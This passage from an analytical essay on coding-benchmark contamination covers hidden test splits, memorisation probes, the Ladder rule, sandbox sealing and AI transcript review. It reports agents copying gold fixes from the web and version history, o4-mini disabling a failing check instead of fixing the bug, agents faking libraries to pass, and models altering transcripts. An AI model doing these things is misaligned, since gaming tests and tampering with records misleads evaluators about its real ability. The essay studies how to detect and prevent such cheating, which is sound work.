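The people who prepare the tasks can also make one split harder. For each SWE-bench Pro task, they write a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the hidden tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed this information from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. Slightly less complete requirements in the commercial split could produce a gap of several points without any contamination.

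The usual way to allow for unequal difficulty is to use the gap of a model that cannot have seen the public tasks as a baseline. If older models drop by 5 points between two splits and a new one drops by 20, something other than difficulty would have to explain the extra 15 points. This assumes that difficulty affects all models equally, which it does not. Under the caps, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 22 percent of its public score on the commercial split and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 48 percent, though both come from Anthropic and neither could have trained on the published tasks. An owner would need several baseline models of about the same ability as the new one, all run with the same harness and limits.

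The held-out split is better than the commercial split for detecting whether a developer trained on the published tasks, because its repositories have the same kind of licence as those in the public split and are just as open to web crawlers. For the same reason, it is a poor test of whether models have memorised the underlying code. A model trained on all 23 open-source repositories could have inflated scores on both the public and held-out splits, with no gap between them. The commercial split can help detect that kind of memorisation, but it differs from the public split in so many other ways that a gap in scores could have other causes.

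An owner starting from scratch could reduce these problems by randomly dividing each repository's tasks between the public and hidden splits. Both splits would then have the same mix of repositories and, on average, the same difficulty. But developers would learn about the code behind the hidden tasks from the public ones. Deng and colleagues avoid this by using separate repositories for the two splits.

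### Asking models what they remember

The owner can also look for memorised answers directly. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django__django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. The correct version is 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes.

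This case is hard to classify. A programmer who knows Django well might also remember the parameter, and keeping the task secret would not have removed the release notes from the web. But the score is supposed to measure whether a model can fix the problem described in the issue, and in this case it depended on remembering the parameter's name.

Benchmark owners could deliberately include a few hidden tasks whose tests require an arbitrary name that appears nowhere else, and leave those tasks out of the score. A model that passed one would almost certainly have had access to the tests.

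To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's label, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details, and after each reply it could reword its question, change the model's general instructions or write the first words of the model's answer. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

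All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** is the clearest case, since it produced the `\Z` fix for Django's username checkers from the task's label alone.
- **GPT-5.2** received a label and part of an issue about logins without a username. It wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, `if username is None or password is None` followed by `return`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function. They come before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so its version could reject valid logins on sites that identify users by email address.
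- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. GPT-5's question had also mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. The quotation is good evidence that the model remembered Astropy's code, and weaker evidence that it remembered the fix.

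OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of contamination for each model, so nobody can work out how far contamination raised their scores. It also does not describe asking models the same kind of questions about tasks they could not have seen, which would show how often a good guess looks like a memory. A model that recites a fix when pressed for it may not rely on that memory in an ordinary test. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure.

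In a simpler test, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam asked models which file needed changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that the models were right up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53 percent on outside material. The second figure gives some idea of how well models guess without having seen a task, though the two sets of files may not be equally easy.

OpenAI also ran its questioning on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This is encouraging, but part of the difference may come from patch length. Gold patches in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. A model may be able to reproduce the main idea of a 107-line patch but not its exact text. A fairer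 comparison would match patches by length or ask about single details, such as a function's name. SWE-bench Pro had also been public for only about five months, which left little time for its tasks to reach new training data.

Questions that test whether a model has memorised held-out tasks would reveal parts of those tasks to any developer that hosts its own model. A benchmark's owner might therefore question models about a small sample of the held-out tasks and then retire that sample.

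### Solving the same task five times

Song's method, published in March 2026, tests for memorisation without asking the model what it remembers. The evaluator gives a model the same task several times, each time in a new session with a fresh copy of the repository and no later version history. Song assumes that a model will write the same code every time if it has memorised the answer, but will vary its code if it works the problem out. Outputs vary somewhat even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because of how servers schedule and combine calculations.

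The method combines three measurements into a contamination score:

score = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*).

Here *g* is the average similarity between the model's patches and the gold patch, *d* is how much the patches differ from one another, and *s* is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. For the Django username task, *g* was 0.911 and the model's five patches were identical, so the score was 0.456 + 0.3 + 0.2, or about 0.96.

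Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three tasks scored above 0.6 and six scored below. In the 15 runs on the high-scoring tasks, the model started with the patch and wrote no analysis. In the other 30 runs, it started with an explanation and took about three times as long.

Song reports "perfect separation" between contaminated and genuine answers, with a 1 in 84 probability of it arising by chance alone. The claim is circular because Song assigned tasks to the two groups partly by looking at the results. Before the experiment, Song listed three tasks as suspected contamination. One of these, the Astropy task that Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted from, scored only 0.509, and Song moved it to the genuine group. Another Astropy task, chosen for its faulty tests, scored 0.641, and Song moved it to the contaminated group. With the original labels, the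 same statistical test gives a probability of 4 in 84, or about 5 percent.

Song also concludes that a third of earlier contamination labels are false positives, based on one task out of three. The evidence for that task's label came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may have memorised the code while Opus 4.6 did not, or both may have memorised it and Opus 4.6 may not have used what it memorised when solving the task.

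Identical answers can also mean that a task is easy. The two clearest cases, with scores of 1.0 and 0.96, both have two-line fixes in Django. For the username task, the issue recommends ending the pattern with `\Z`, so a model with no memory of the fix could well write the same patch five times. The model also solved only these two tasks. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish memorised tasks from short, easy ones.

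Some evidence of memorisation can't be explained by the tasks being easy. Song reports that the model's patches for the two Django tasks fitted the code exactly, even though the model was not shown the repository. Such patches require the file's location and the lines around the change, which suggests that the model had memorised Django's source code. It is less clear whether it had also memorised the fixes.

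Song acknowledges that the sample is small, that only one model was tested and that the reasoning test needs to be checked on new tasks, and says a 30-task extension is in progress. A more informative extension would add easy two-line tasks written after the model's training data ended. If the model gave identical answers to those too, the method would be measuring how easy a task is rather than whether the model had memorised it. Developers could also defeat the check on written analysis by training models to produce an explanation before every answer.

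For now, Cross-Context Verification is better for choosing which tasks to inspect more closely than for proving contamination. It is practical for the owner of a hidden set, who can run it through an ordinary interface without access to a model's training data.

### How feedback wears out a hidden set

A hidden set can lose its value even if no task leaks. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a model, tests them all on the 276 commercial tasks and releases the one with the best score. All 20 are equally able, with a true pass rate of 50 percent. The standard error of each score is

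√(0.5 × 0.5 / 276) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is expected to be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The developer would therefore report about 55.6 percent for a model whose true rate is 50. Nobody has seen a task or memorised an answer, but the extra 5.6 points are luck and would disappear on new tasks.

The effect is smaller for larger sets, about 3.5 points for 731 tasks and 3.2 for 858. It is also smaller when the variants resemble one another, as they usually do. Two versions of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so one is less likely to score much higher than the other by luck. If the correlation between the variants' scores is 0.75, the expected excess on 276 tasks falls by half, to 2.8 points.

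Repeated rounds make the problem worse. A developer can keep whichever change raised the score, build new variants on it and test again. Neither the developer nor a reader can tell from the scores alone which changes are real improvements and which only suit the particular hidden tasks.

How fast this happens depends on how much the owner reveals. A score on 276 tasks can take 277 values, so it carries at most about 8 bits of information. A list of which tasks were solved can carry up to 276 bits. With such a list for each variant, a developer could find out which variant does best on each kind of task and combine the variants. Publishing results task by task helps outsiders check a benchmark, but it also wears out a hidden set faster.

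Scale Labs, Scale AI's research and leaderboard arm, says it features a model only the first time the model's organisation encounters the prompts. This is meant to stop a developer from making many attempts and choosing the best score. Scale AI seems to apply the rule loosely, however, since Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard includes several generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the rule were applied strictly, each company would have only the models from its first round. That would make the leaderboard much less useful, because most readers want to know about new models from companies that have already been tested.

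### The Ladder rule

*The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) proposes a way to allow repeated entries in machine-learning competitions with hidden test data. The competition's owner first chooses a margin. The owner then scores each entry privately and compares it with the best score published so far. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the owner publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the owner repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the entry did not beat it by more than the margin.

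Most entries therefore get the same reply, which reveals very little. With a margin of 6 points and a starting score of 50 percent, the published best can rise at most eight times, however many entries arrive. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, even when entrants base each entry on all the earlier replies.

The margin is hard to choose for a coding benchmark. If the owner publishes the score of the first of the 20 equal variants and then applies a 6-point margin to the rest, there is still about a 45 percent chance, ignoring the rounding, that at least one of the other 19 clears it. This is mostly because the first variant may have scored low by chance. A 9-point margin reduces the chance to about 16 percent. But it would have hidden every step between the top five models on SWE-bench Pro's public leaderboard,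 because those steps range from 2.4 to 5.8 points.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak for small test sets, because the possible error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. For 20 entries and 276 tasks, the main term in Blum and Hardt's bound is

(ln(20 × 276) / 276)^(1/3) ≈ 0.31,

or 31 percentage points before any constants. The rule works better in practice than this worst case, but the proof offers little reassurance at the size of most coding benchmarks.

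Blum and Hardt also describe a version that has no fixed margin and instead requires a statistically significant improvement over the previous best on the same items. This works better for similar models, because a smaller difference is enough to distinguish two variants that agree on most tasks. An owner of a coding benchmark could combine this version with a second hidden set that nobody uses during development. The owner would test models on the first set as they come out, and on the second only once, perhaps at the end of a year. If a developer's models had steadily adapted to the first set, their scores should drop more on the second set than other developers' scores do. Scale AI's 858 held-out tasks could be the second set if the company has not already used them for routine testing.

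The Ladder rule controls only what developers learn from published scores. Outsiders never see the entries that failed to clear the margin, so they have to trust the owner to apply the rule honestly.

### Whether private tests last longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tested whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer by studying saturation in 60 language model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models can no longer be told apart and their scores are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise owners not to rely on private test sets alone.

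Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few for the study's negative result to show that secrecy does not delay saturation. The study rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been among them, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5 percent level, because chance alone would produce it 6.5 percent of the time. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the groups on a continuous scale, which is more sensitive, but an average over four benchmarks is still very uncertain.

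The way the study measures saturation adds to the uncertainty. The study divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, then calculates an index of exp(−*R*²). An index near 1 means that the top models are almost level. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the study replaces the number of tasks with its square root when calculating the standard error, so it treats a benchmark with 731 tasks as if it had 27.

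This makes moderate differences look like noise. If the top five models on a 731-task benchmark ranged from 46 to 54 percent, the index would be about 0.71, which counts as high saturation in the study. By an ordinary calculation, the first and fifth models would be clearly different, since the 95 percent margin on their 8-point gap is about 5 points. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the number of tasks used in the calculation.

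Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. A benchmark can saturate without any leak, because models have become good at the work. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if one developer's model has memorised the answers and scores higher than the rest. Akhtar and colleagues did not measure contamination separately, but recorded it with wrong answers, ambiguous questions and other faults as quality issues. Their result therefore has little bearing on whether hiding tasks prevents memorisation, which is the main reason for hiding them.

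SWE-bench Pro has saturated quickly, and its public scores do not show why. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best public score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The first figure matches GPT-5's score under the 50-turn cap, so looser limits account for part of the rise. OpenAI also stopped recommending the benchmark because it judged about 30 percent of the public tasks faulty. By October, Scale Labs listed three models above 99 percent on a second version, SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full.

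These scores could come from better models, from training on the public tasks, or from training on many similar tasks. Testing the same models on the held-out split would help distinguish these explanations. If the models also scored close to the top there, training on the public tasks would be an unlikely cause. If they scored 20 points lower, while older models did about equally well on both splits, memorisation or tuning to the public tasks would be the most likely explanation.

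## Sealing the test environment and reviewing the runs

Run-time leakage is possible because a coding agent needs a shell to run commands. The shell also lets it read any file in the sandbox and any website the evaluator has left accessible. The fix for an old bug may be in the version history, on the web, or in a newer release of the software.

Agents can still find the real solution when tasks come from a company's own code. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tests agents on ten tasks made from its own pull requests. Surya Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, reports that agents retrieved the real solution in 49 of 339 attempts. In 32 of these, the agent reused the solution directly, and in the other 17 it consulted the solution while writing its own.

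Angulo and colleagues treat run-time leakage as a property of a single run. A model's training data is the same in every test, but run-time leakage also depends on the harness, the network settings and what the model happens to try. A benchmark's owner therefore can't certify in advance that other people's runs will be clean. On the same ten tasks in Superconductor's tests, Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of 30 attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. After the company sealed the environment and reran the benchmark, the top-ranked entry, a version of Grok 4.5, fell to eighth.

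### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, was written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model obtains the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic grading. In one CAISI run, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. It disabled the check instead and passed without knowing anything about the human fix.

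Angulo and colleagues distinguish looking up an answer from exploiting the grader by asking whether the model's action changed what it knew about the answer or how the grader treated a finished answer. The two problems need different remedies. Cutting off the network stops a model from looking up a fix but doesn't fix a weak grader. Better tests don't catch copying, because a copied gold patch is correct and passes all of them.

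### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Some of the highest figures for run-time leakage come from Cursor, the coding-tool company behind CursorBench. Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's use of an AI auditor to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the whole transcript, but not whether the patch had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful runs. The model had found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of all runs and in the version history in 9 percent.

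Cursor then repeated the test in a stricter harness that hid the version history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries, where programmers download libraries. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
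| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Sealing the environment reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by almost three points in the standard harness but trailed it by more than four in the strict one.

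Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63 percent of its successes, or about 55 percent of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points under the strict harness. If the harness had no other effect, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Scale AI's revised version of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. One leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of these, or 68 percent, when GitHub was blocked. Some of the other 114 might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available.

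The fall in the score is better evidence than the auditor's 63 percent. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor and mentions no human check of its verdicts, whereas the scores come from the benchmark's own tests. But the strict harness also blocks documentation and other legitimate help, so the fall may overstate the effect of copied answers.

Cursor sells a coding agent, makes Composer 2.5, and uses these results to argue for benchmarks built from non-public code, like its own. But the results are unfavourable to Composer, which had the largest fall in score on SWE-bench Pro. Jain says Cursor does not consider Composer's standard score on that benchmark reliable.

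Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve fixes far more often than older ones. That fits the three Claude and Composer models in the table, though he notes that GPT models do not show the same increase. The rate also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the fall was 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings, compared with 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Telling the model to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to find the fix. The newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs when Dan and colleagues ran it with the network open.

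*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on game programming, also made a paired comparison, running five combinations of model and settings with the network open and then sealed. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original project's source code, and those four solved more repository tasks than they did with it sealed.

### Why CAISI found so few cases

CAISI found a far lower rate on SWE-bench Verified. It searched old logs of five models, each of which had tried 498 tasks once, and confirmed that in two of the 2,490 runs the model passed by reading a newer version of the code. Both runs were by OpenAI's o3. The rate is 0.08 percent, which CAISI rounds to 0.1 percent and calls a lower bound.

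Part of the difference comes from how CAISI and Cursor count. CAISI reports a share of all runs and Cursor a share of successful runs, but Cursor's figure is still about 55 percent as a share of all runs. CAISI also counted only cases that people had confirmed. It acknowledges that its search may have missed some, but it would have to have missed more than a thousand to explain a difference this large.

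Access to the internet or to later commits does not explain much either. CAISI had left the internet open so that models could install software. Claude Opus 4 had viewed commits from after the starting point, so at least some of the sandboxes contained later version history, but none of those commits was the fix itself.

The models tested are a more likely explanation. CAISI tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, all of them older than Opus 4.8. When Cursor applied its method to Opus 4.6, the score fell by less than one point on both benchmarks, which suggests that Cursor would also have found little in CAISI's logs. The tasks may matter too, because the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are older and often very short, and a model that remembers a fix has less need to search for it.

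### Leaks through version history

Cursor blocked several routes at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each one contributed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division, 2026) isolated one route, access to later versions of each project. The team ran models on SWE-bench Pro's public containers, which still held those versions, and on copies that were identical except that the later history had been removed. Each model attempted every task five times.

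Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5 to 50.6 percent, Sonnet 4.6's from 53.7 to 50.0, and GPT-5.4's from 59.9 to 56.6. The scores of ten other models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI changed by about one point or less, which is within the margin of error. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied fixes from commit histories.

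The result for Opus 4.6 seems to conflict with Cursor's, since Cursor removed the history and most internet access and saw almost no change. The harness may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues prompt Claude models to use their tools heavily, for example with "make 50+ tool calls", and a model that explores more is more likely to come across later history.

An experiment with four smaller Qwen models supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues told the models to check a file's history before editing it, which is reasonable advice for a programmer. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8 percent with this instruction and the later history in place, compared with 49.7 percent with the usual instructions in the cleaned containers. A harness author could therefore raise a score by about 17 points without intending to cheat.

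Leaks like this can also mislead someone who repeats a test to check it. Gupta and colleagues measured 57.8 percent for Qwen3-Coder Next in the public containers, well above the 44.3 percent its developer published, and might have concluded that their harness was much better. In the cleaned containers the model scored 43.4 percent, so most of the apparent improvement came from the later history.

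### Harnesses that supply the answer

Rajendhran cites an audit by DebugML, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, which found thousands of instances of cheating across at least 28 benchmark submissions. Some agents had searched version history or looked up public answers.

The people who write a harness can also put the answer in the model's instructions or files, and sealing the sandbox does not prevent this. Readers can check for it only if they can see everything the harness gave the model at the start, including the instructions, tool descriptions and any added files. The risk is greatest on public benchmarks whose entrants write and run their own harnesses. A held-out set offers better protection because outside entrants do not have the answers, but it does not protect against an evaluator who has the gold patches and wants a model to do well.

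### Building a sandbox that others can reproduce

An evaluator can close most of these routes before a run starts. The first step is to pin the container image, a package that holds the project's code and the operating system and libraries it needs. The evaluator should record a fingerprint of the image's exact contents, since an owner can replace an image without changing its name. SWE-bench, for example, has removed later history from its images, but Jain explains that Cursor's copies were older than that repair.

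Everything in the image should also be at least as old as the task. One of Cursor's tasks used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the image included a copy of jq built after the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and started looking for the fix.

The next step is to remove every version of the project later than the starting point and to limit network access. Evaluators differ in how strictly they do this.

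| Evaluation | Version history | Network while the model works |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | No commit with the fix | Only the server that runs the model |
| Cursor's strict harness | A single commit with the starting code | Approved package registries |
| VulnBump | A single commit with the starting code | Most of the web, but not GitHub or its mirrors |
| Superconductor | Everything up to the starting point | As before, except for a block on GitHub |

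Superconductor's approach to commit history is closer to normal work, because programmers often check why a colleague wrote a line. Rajendhran's team audited the new runs and found no references to the fix or to any later commit.

Blocking only selected websites is less reliable than cutting off internet access entirely. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that GitHub was harder to block than it had expected. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark about replacing vulnerable libraries, had to exempt two projects from its GitHub block because their setup downloads files from there. Package registries are also a risk, since they carry newer releases that may contain the fix. An evaluator could use a package index that hides later releases, as SWE-bench-Live does when it builds its tasks, or install everything in advance and disconnect the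 sandbox. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline.

Blocking the sandbox's network is not enough if the model has a search tool that runs outside the sandbox, so Dan and colleagues switch such tools off.

Programmers use the web, so a sealed test measures something narrower than everyday work. VulnBump leaves most of the web open, including guides to moving between library versions. This is reasonable for a benchmark about upgrading libraries, but it gives the model more chances to find the answer. Sealing is easier to justify for ordinary bug-fixing tasks, because a programmer facing a new bug has no existing fix to look up.

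Each run should start from a fresh copy of the image. Otherwise, the model could find answers in files left by an earlier attempt or in a download cache that several sandboxes share.

The evaluator should also grade the agent's work in a separate environment. SWE-bench Pro originally ran the hidden tests in the sandbox the agent had just used, so changes outside the patch could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now save the patch, apply it to a clean copy of the image and run the tests there. In a few runs, agents that could not download a library had made a fake one, and their work passed in the old sandbox but failed in the clean copy. If the grades from the old sandbox and the clean copy differ, the team grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results.

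A clean container can't detect a fake library inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues also inspect patches for signs of one. They reopen the network during grading because 32 tasks download libraries while the tests run. Storing those libraries in the image would be safer, since the tests run the model's code with the network open. It would also keep those tasks working if a download later disappeared.

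*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of longer projects, treats all code from the agent as untrusted. Its grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero. Development also included attacks on the graders to find weaknesses.

The last step is to record the settings. Dan and colleagues list the version of each harness, the 50-minute time limit per task and the network rule for each phase. They release their scripts and every task's grade in both the old and the clean environment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, because a slower machine can leave a model with less time to work. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks,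 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* shows what happens without such records. CAISI had left the internet open when running SWE-bench Verified, while other evaluators ran it offline. Because CAISI had found no clear rule in the benchmark's documentation, it learned of the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts. Even with a full record of settings, outsiders must take the evaluator's word unless secure hardware can prove which program ran.

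### Reviewing the transcripts

Sealing may leave open a route that nobody has thought of, so evaluators also need to read what the models did. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI explains how it uses AI models to search them. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and does not count, the original score and the gold patch. They point to the relevant messages and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI's results include only cases with an average confidence rating of at least 5 that a person then confirmed.

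Cursor hid the result from its auditor, while CAISI tells its reviewers whether the run passed. Hiding the result keeps the auditor from being more suspicious of successful runs. But CAISI found that reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the model had succeeded, and became more reliable when they knew the intended solution. Clearer rules in the task instructions also reduced false alarms.

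Neither organisation has published an error rate for its reviewers. Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. If models looked up the answer in 0.1 percent of runs, and a reviewer caught 90 percent of these but wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean runs, only about 1 in 12 flagged runs would be a real case. If models looked up the answer in half of all runs, as in Cursor's audit, almost every flag from the same reviewer would be correct.

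To estimate how many cases the reviewers missed, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones. Even if they read 300 unflagged runs and found nothing, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In CAISI's set of 2,490 runs, that would be about 25 cases, compared with the two it found.

A simple rule is easier to apply than a reviewer's judgement but can be unfair. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids web fetching. Where access to version history cannot be switched off, it counts a passing run as failed if the model used either of two common commands for reading that history. At Superconductor, one of these was the command agents used most, but only 49 of 339 runs retrieved the solution, so the same rule would probably have failed many honest runs there.

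Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run in which the model looked up the answer. CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. If Cursor had marked as failures all the runs in which Opus 4.8 succeeded by retrieving the answer, the model would have scored about 32 percent, compared with 73.0 percent in the strict harness. Repeating the affected runs in a sealed sandbox gives a fairer estimate of ability. Counting them as failures makes more sense when the instructions clearly forbade looking up the answer and the evaluator wants to measure whether models follow instructions.

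Isolation failed in a July 2026 evaluation incident, and Angulo and colleagues recount that models also altered some of the transcripts. A transcript comes from inside the sandbox, so it cannot prove that the isolation worked. Evaluators also need records that the model cannot reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on another machine.

### What to publish when the tasks are secret

Published transcripts let outsiders find problems that the evaluator missed. CAISI points out that SWE-bench's public archive made it possible to assess how the leak through version history had affected earlier leaderboard results. An evaluator with a held-out set can't publish every transcript, and removing the passages that quote the tasks might not be enough, since file and function names can identify a project.

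CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. The benchmark's owner would then have to treat those tasks as public and replace them. If models looked up the answer in 5 percent of runs, a sample of 60 runs on different tasks would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such run, but only about a 6 percent chance if the rate were 0.1 percent. Each published sample of that size would use up 7 percent of Scale AI's 858 held-out tasks. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample at random after the runs have finished, so that the evaluator cannot choose the cleanest runs.

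The evaluator can publish other information without revealing any tasks. CAISI recommends publishing the settings and the method of transcript review. It would also help to publish the general instructions, the number of runs that reviewers flagged and people confirmed, the results of checks on unflagged runs, and the number of blocked attempts to reach the network. Outsiders would still have to trust these figures, but they could notice missing precautions and compare evaluators.

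Under CAISI's method, the reviewer model receives the gold patch as well as the task and the transcript. If the model runs on its developer's servers, AI review can therefore expose a held-out set more than the test does. An evaluator can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own machines, though the review may be somewhat less accurate.

Few evaluators seem to publish even basic precautions. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. In 21 of these documents, the model could have obtained outside information during the test, but only one of the 21 clearly stated a control such as network limits or transcript review. The readers often disagreed about whether a document stated a control, so the share that did could be anywhere from zero to 45 percent, depending on whose judgement one accepts. Angulo and colleagues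 propose that each score come with a short record listing network access, cleaning of the environment, transcript review and outside monitoring, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

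## Checking hidden tasks for faults

A model can work in a sealed sandbox on a task it has never seen and still get the wrong grade if the task is faulty. The hidden tests may reject correct code or accept code that does not work. Outsiders can find such faults in a public benchmark but not in a secret one, whose owner has little reason to announce them.

Hidden tests are fair only if the task description covers everything they check. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a description asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, the owner may test it on a JSON file nobody has seen before. If the description asks for two formats but the tests also require a third, a program that handles only the first two fails even though it does what the description asked.

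### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI gave faulty tests and memorisation as its two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. It selected 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

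The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 18.8 percent, they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1 percent had various other problems. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that does the same work in a function with another name fails with an import error.

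OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, and faulty tasks are likely to be overrepresented among those, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks do show that at least 16.4 percent of the full 500 are faulty. If no model could pass any of those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 percent, barely above what models had already reached. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the real maximum may be somewhat higher.

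These faults had also survived an earlier review. Before OpenAI released the 500 tasks in 2024, three engineers had checked each one independently.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and explored each task's repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

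The agent review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4 percent) were broken, and the engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four kinds. The examples below come from its two audits, except the low-coverage example, which comes from Dan and colleagues.

| Fault | Effect on the grade | Example |
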